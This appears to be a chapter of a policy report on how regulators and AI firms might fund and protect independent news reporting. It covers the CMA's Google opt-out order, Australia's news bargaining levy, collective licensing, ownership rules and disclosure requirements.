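For years publishers could not keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without risking their place in its search results. In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages from both training and retrieval, one page at a time if they wish, and barred it from lowering their search ranking for doing so (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Google must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how users engage with their work in AI answers.

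Many publishers had wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one and see what Google collected. The CMA judged separate crawlers about as effective as the other remedy but less proportionate. It pointed out that with two crawlers, somebody would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally.

The order does not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects that the right to refuse will help publishers negotiate, and it may do more later to secure a "fair exchange of value". But refusing gives a publisher leverage only if Google would be worse off without its pages. If 20 sites explain a new parking rule and one withdraws, Google can use the other 19. The CMA does not expect withdrawals from training to reduce the quality of Google's AI significantly, partly because Google already has a large index. This suggests that most publishers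 could not demand much.

Refusals may also make the last step in the forecast more likely, because they leave later models with less independent reporting and a larger share of state-controlled news.

The European Union may go further. In July its competition regulators asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out, which the company plans to offer worldwide. The answers could determine whether Google faces another large fine, according to the Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Five French publishers' groups have since added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. The fine could reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. But EU fines go into the EU budget, so the money would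 not pay for reporting.

In a separate French complaint, a publishers' association is asking for payment from Google directly. In July the French competition authority told Meta to draw up a payment plan and resume talks with news publishers, and the association wants the same order against Google, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. France has fined Google before for failing to agree terms with publishers, so the threat is credible. Whether small newspapers would benefit depends on whether the association negotiates for all its members or the largest ones make their own deals.

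### Bargaining as a group

Many small publishers have no deal because the paperwork would cost more than their text is worth. Suppose an AI firm would pay $5,000 a year for a small newspaper's articles, but negotiating and managing the contract costs $10,000. The firm would not sign a contract with that newspaper or with 999 others like it. If all 1,000 sold their work through one organisation, a single contract could bring in $5 million and might cost $100,000 to manage.

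Open Markets Institute suggests extended collective licensing, in which a licensing organisation's agreement also covers publishers that never joined it, and statutory licences, under which the law requires AI firms to pay for the content they use. If every AI firm could buy the same text on the same terms, no firm could keep it exclusive, and a newcomer could train on it too. But publishers would usually lose the right to refuse, so a country would have to choose, for each use of the text, between giving every AI firm access and letting publishers refuse.

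Both kinds of licence need a rule for dividing the money. Paying by the page would reward anyone who used a chatbot to fill a site with pages. The Open Markets Institute also proposes paying according to which texts influenced an answer. This would be fairer, but AI firms would have to trace that influence, and nobody can yet do this well for text used in training.

### Australia's levy

Australia passed a news payment law in August 2026. It charges Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn 2.5 percent of their Australian advertising revenue unless they sign deals with at least eight news businesses, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. Blocking news, as Facebook did in Canada, does not exempt a platform from the charge. The charge applies to large social media and search services with more than A$250 million in Australian advertising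 revenue, according to the Australian Taxation Office's page *News Bargaining Incentive*.

Deals with publishers reduce what a platform owes under Australia's levy on tech giants by more than the platform spends on them. Newsfirst's *Australia Passes Law To Levy Tech Giants* reports that each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the levy, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one cancels A$2. No deal can count for more than 25 percent of the levy. The government planned to lower that limit to 17 percent but reversed the change after Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

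Suppose a platform has A$1 billion in advertising revenue and so owes a levy of A$25 million. It signs three large publishers, each up to the limit, and divides the rest among five small ones. If the limit applies to the levy a deal cancels, the platform would pay the following.

| Recipients | Levy cancelled | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Three large publishers | A$18.75 million | A$12.5 million |
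| Five small publishers | A$6.25 million | A$3.1 million |
| Total | A$25 million | A$15.6 million |

The three large publishers get 80 percent of the money, and any small publisher without a deal gets nothing.

If the platform signs no deals, the full A$25 million goes into a fund that a government department divides by formula. According to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), 10 percent is split equally between the news agency Australian Associated Press and grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000. Companies share the rest based on how many people they employ to report, check or edit news. Each worker counts as 1.2 workers if the employer is a regional outlet, has revenue under A$50 million or serves a diverse community.

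Suppose one big company employs 1,000 such people and 50 regional papers employ ten each. The regional papers, with a third of the workers, would receive 37.5 percent of the main pot, or about A$8.4 million, and the big company would get A$14.1 million. Small publishers do much better from the fund than from the deals in the table, and journalism as a whole receives A$25 million instead of A$15.6 million. But the platforms choose between the fund and the deals, and the deals cost them less.

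The formula has an advantage over payments based on novelty because it pays an employer as much for a second reporter who investigates the town's water as for the first. Companies that take the money must also maintain their number of editorial workers the following year. But the formula pays the same for ten reporters in one newsroom as for ten in separate newsrooms of the same kind, so it doesn't specifically reward independence. It also excludes people who mainly write opinion, which avoids subsidising propaganda but does little for viewpoint diversity.

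UTS concludes that every likely outcome seems to favour the larger companies. Parliament rejected amendments that would have given small publishers a bigger share. The law also does not cover AI platforms, as AdNews points out, so OpenAI and Anthropic owe nothing under it. Extending it to them would require a new base for the charge, since an AI firm can earn most of its money from subscriptions. A 1 percent levy on the two firms' combined revenue would raise about $1 billion a year, or 5 percent of the $20 billion that newspapers worldwide might spend on reporting.

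### Money that somebody else hands out

Keller prefers a levy on commercial AI services to fees for each use of a page, and would spend the proceeds on institutions that produce knowledge. If an independent board awarded the grants, AI firms could pay for reporting without choosing the subjects or the reporters. This would mainly affect the second and third links, because AI firms' money would no longer give them control.

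Canada has come close to separating paying for news from deciding who gets the money. Under its Online News Act, Google agreed in 2023 to pay C$100 million a year, and a non-profit organisation, the Canadian Journalism Collective, divides the money among news businesses. Google therefore cannot cut off a newspaper for criticising it. But Google chose the organisation, so the separation is incomplete. The fund also relies on one company, because Meta decided to block news instead of paying.

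Public funding has a different weakness, because even a board that makes every grant independently can learn what annoys the politicians who set its budget. Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to stand between politicians and the stations it supported, and approved its budget two years in advance to protect it from sudden cuts. In July 2025, after President Trump accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation announced the next month that it would close. The BBC has proved more durable, but British ministers still decide how much its licence fee can rise.

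The European Media Freedom Act addresses a similar danger in government advertising. Its preamble describes opaque and biased spending as a "powerful tool" for influencing or capturing the media. It calls on governments to publish their criteria in advance, name the recipients and amounts, and spread the money among a variety of outlets where possible. A news fund could follow the same rules. Australia's formula leaves officials little room to reward friends, although the responsible minister can change the weighting and will define which communities count as diverse.

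A grant committee can recognise that a town needs a second reporter covering its water, which is not possible with a formula, but committee members also have their own preferences. Suppose each committee would support 30 percent of good proposals. A reporter who applies to five committees that judge independently has about an 83 percent chance of at least one acceptance. If all five want the same kind of journalism, the chance stays at 30 percent. Splitting a levy among several funds therefore helps only if different people run the funds and use different criteria. The funds should also avoid judging applicants by how much they have published, since company money can increase that amount.

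### Ownership rules and a buyer that owns nothing

Ownership limits act on the third and fourth links by keeping more outlets under separate owners. One of the main limits in the United States bars any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39 percent of households. In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to repeal this limit, effective 11 January 2027. According to the Federal Register (2026), the FCC will instead review each large deal for its effects on local service, competition and viewpoint diversity.

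Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) reports that critics dispute the FCC's authority to remove the ownership limit. The FCC argues that Congress's instruction to "modify its rules" also lets it change them again later.

Case-by-case review could block a harmful merger below the old limit or allow a useful one above it, but it also gives officials a favour to trade. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) reported one expert's warning that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, could use the new power to shake down broadcasters. In Besley and Prat's model, merger approval is the kind of favour that can secure an owner's silence. A fixed limit is cruder, but officials cannot use it to reward owners.

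Neither version would apply to an AI firm that bought reporting but owned no stations, so the firm could pay for half the country's local news without FCC approval.

Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act requires EU countries to assess how a media merger would affect public opinion, editorial independence and the range of outlets. Carlini and Parcu, in *How article 22 aims to tackle market power*, point out that the owners' other business interests count against a merger. Those interests would be very large if the buyer were an AI firm. Authorities also consider whether an outlet could survive without the merger, and they can require permanent protection for its journalists as a condition of approval.

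But Article 22 applies only to mergers. The Act takes its definition of a merger from EU competition law, which requires a lasting change in who controls a business. A contract can sometimes give a customer that much control, but an ordinary licence to use articles does not. Carlini and Parcu also note that the test does not apply when a company grows on its own or its competitors close.

| What an AI firm might do | Would Article 22 apply? |
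|---|---|
| Buy a national newspaper | Yes, if the deal could significantly affect pluralism |
| License articles from 100 newspapers | No, because control of the newspapers does not change |
| Hire 1,000 reporters for its own newsroom | No, because it is growing without a merger |
| Become a newspaper's only large customer as other income disappears | Probably not, unless the contract gives it control |

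The Act defines a media service provider as a business that chooses and organises content for the public. An AI firm with its own newsroom might qualify, so a merger between two such newsrooms could trigger the test. A firm that only bought articles to train a model could more easily argue that it was not a media service provider.

Even ordinary mergers often don't get a proper assessment. Article 22 has applied since August 2025, but that year only four EU countries had separate rules for assessing media mergers and sixteen used only ordinary competition rules, according to the CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute. The CMPF's *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2026) reports that Finland passed a law in 2025, while France had not drafted one by mid-2026. The European Commission had not issued its guidelines for the test either.

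The European Board for Media Services, a group of national regulators, can give its own opinion on mergers that affect the wider EU market. In April 2026 it opposed the sale of Ringier's Hungarian publications to a group that critics consider close to the government. But it gave no formal opinion when the publisher Rossel bought its rival IPM, which left Rossel as sole or joint owner of every French-language printed daily in Belgium. The Board expressed concern about a near-monopoly but considered the case essentially national. Belgium had no test of its own for media mergers, and its competition authority approved the deal with light conditions.

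A law could treat any customer that supplies more than, say, 30 percent of a newsroom's income as if it were an owner, and require a contract that gives the customer no say over coverage or the choice of editor. The law would also have to count AI firms' combined share, because five of them could each supply 20 percent of a newspaper's income, and together all of it, without any one crossing the threshold.

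### What AI firms could publish

Rules could also apply directly to AI firms' purchases. Unlike the proposal to limit the accuracy of AI advice, these rules would not require a firm to make its product worse.

A rule could require firms to eventually publish the reporting they commission, so that outsiders can find mistakes in it. Requiring immediate publication might stop firms from buying it. In the earlier example, an article cost 100 to produce and was worth 120 to a firm that kept it exclusive, but only 40 if everyone could read it. The firm would still break even if it earned three-quarters of the exclusive value before publication, because it would get 90 from the exclusive period and 10, a quarter of 40, afterward. That might take a few days for a news story. A training exercise in tax law could stay valuable for years, and the law might change before publication, leaving a correction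 of little use.

Disclosure would be cheaper. The Open Markets Institute wants AI firms to reveal the terms of their deals, their pricing and the data they use. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but readers can't use it to find out who paid for a particular article. A label on each article could name the funder and the original reporter. If forty pages all credited one reporter's water samples, a developer could treat them as one source. The labels would fail when somebody rewrote an article and left them out. Publishing prices may also help a few large buyers keep payments low, because they could see what their rivals pay.

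AI firms could also pay a second reporter to reinvestigate some of the reports they buy, without revealing what the first reporter found. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 reports, a tenth of which are wrong, and rechecks 100 chosen at random. On average, ten of those 100 will be wrong, and a second reporter who is right 90 percent of the time will contradict nine of them. The second reporter will also wrongly contradict nine of the 90 correct reports, so the firm will have 18 disagreements to resolve. Rechecking adds about 10 percent to the cost and catches only about nine of the 100 errors, but it shows which subjects and reporters need more checking. It works much less well if both reporters rely on the same laboratory.

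Archives can help preserve independent sources for later models. A library can save a page and record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text is altered. This proves that the page existed by a certain date. A date before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes it very likely that a person wrote the text. For later texts, a library would need other evidence, such as interview recordings. Publishers who fear copying may refuse to deposit their work, although a library could restrict access and admit AI developers only under a licence. An archive should also keep each correction with the article it corrects, so that later users don't mistake the error for fact.

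Firms could also publish measures of diversity, such as how many positions their base models give on old and recent disputes, and how many separate investigations support their answers to a sample of local questions. An outside body should set the questions and change them every year, because firms would probably choose ones that made them look good.

### Paying for difference

Any reward for variety can also reward falsehood. Suppose ten reporters test a town's water, which contains lead, and an AI firm pays a $500 bonus to anyone who disagrees with the majority. An honest reporter who is wrong 10 percent of the time would earn an average of $50 per test. A dishonest one who expected the others to find lead could report finding none and collect $500 every time. The firm's diversity score would improve, but its model would learn to report that experts disagree about whether the water contains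 lead.

The firm can avoid this by paying for a separate investigation instead of a different conclusion. It would agree on the fee before anyone knew the result and require the reporter to show how the samples were taken. A reporter who confirmed the first account would then earn as much as one who contradicted it. On questions of value, such as whether to replace the pipes now or over 20 years, the firm could pay for the best case for each position while requiring all the writers to use the same facts. Somebody would still have to decide which positions to include, and an AI firm, a government and a grant committee might each leave out a different one.

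### More buyers and users of text

Publicly funded AI could add a buyer with different aims. A public developer could pay for reports on council meetings that few customers ask about, then publish them for everyone. Keller wants governments to invest in such systems, partly because he doubts that commercial firms alone will sustain a varied supply of information, though he thinks this is a distant prospect. But a government that ran its own model might favour its own account of events, so the developer would need the same protection from ministers that a public broadcaster has.

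More organisations can adapt an open-weight model and decide how it answers, because anyone can download its trained parameters. If developers also release the base model, as Olmo 3's did, outsiders can check whether post-training has removed positions that were in the pretraining text. But all versions of one model start from the same pretraining text, so they add few independent sources unless their users add new material.

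Rules that require developers to pay for training text could make free models harder to build, because a developer that gives its model away has little revenue to buy text with. Lawmakers could exempt non-profit developers from the fees, but a large firm might then train its own models on the output of the exempt ones and get much of the benefit without paying. A charge on sales of commercial AI services would close most of that loophole, because the large firm would owe it wherever its training text came from.
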